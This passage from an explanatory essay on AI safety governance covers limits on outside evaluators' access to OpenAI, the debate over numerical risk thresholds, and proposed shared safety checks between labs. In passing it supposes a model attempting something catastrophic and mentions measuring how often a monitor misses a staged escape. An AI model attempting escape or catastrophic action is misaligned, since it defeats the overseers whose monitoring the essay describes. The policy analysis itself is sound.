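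The assessors' access is also limited. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Apollo can at least publish its conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them.

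### Should there be a numerical limit?

Some researchers want developers to state numerically how much risk they accept. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that a developer could limit how many percentage points a system adds to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage. With such a limit, the public can see what risk a company is taking on its behalf. Outsiders also have a basis for judging whether a capability threshold is strict enough, which a description such as "very low" does not provide.

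The objection is that nobody can show whether a model meets the limit. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years of use. A developer might estimate a 1 in 100 chance per year that a model attempts something catastrophic and a 1 in 100 chance that the safeguards fail to stop it, which meets the limit exactly. If both estimates are ten times too low, the true risk is 1 in 100 per year. The developer has no failure model or record of catastrophes to correct the estimates with, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to estimate low.

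Estimates of the space shuttle's risk show how wrong such guesses can be. In his appendix to the report on the Challenger accident, Feynman wrote that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions. The managers' number was worse than no number because it made the programme look far safer than it was. But supporters of numerical limits can argue that if both groups had merely called the risk "low", nobody would have noticed that their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

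Koessler and colleagues want companies to use numerical risk limits to set capability thresholds, then base decisions mostly on those thresholds, because risk is so hard to estimate. This seems reasonable as long as companies publish the guesses that connect those thresholds to the risk limits. Some of the numbers can be measured, such as how often a monitor misses a staged escape, and outsiders could check those first.

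Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limits, but companies may act first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, and that OpenAI has not yet said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.
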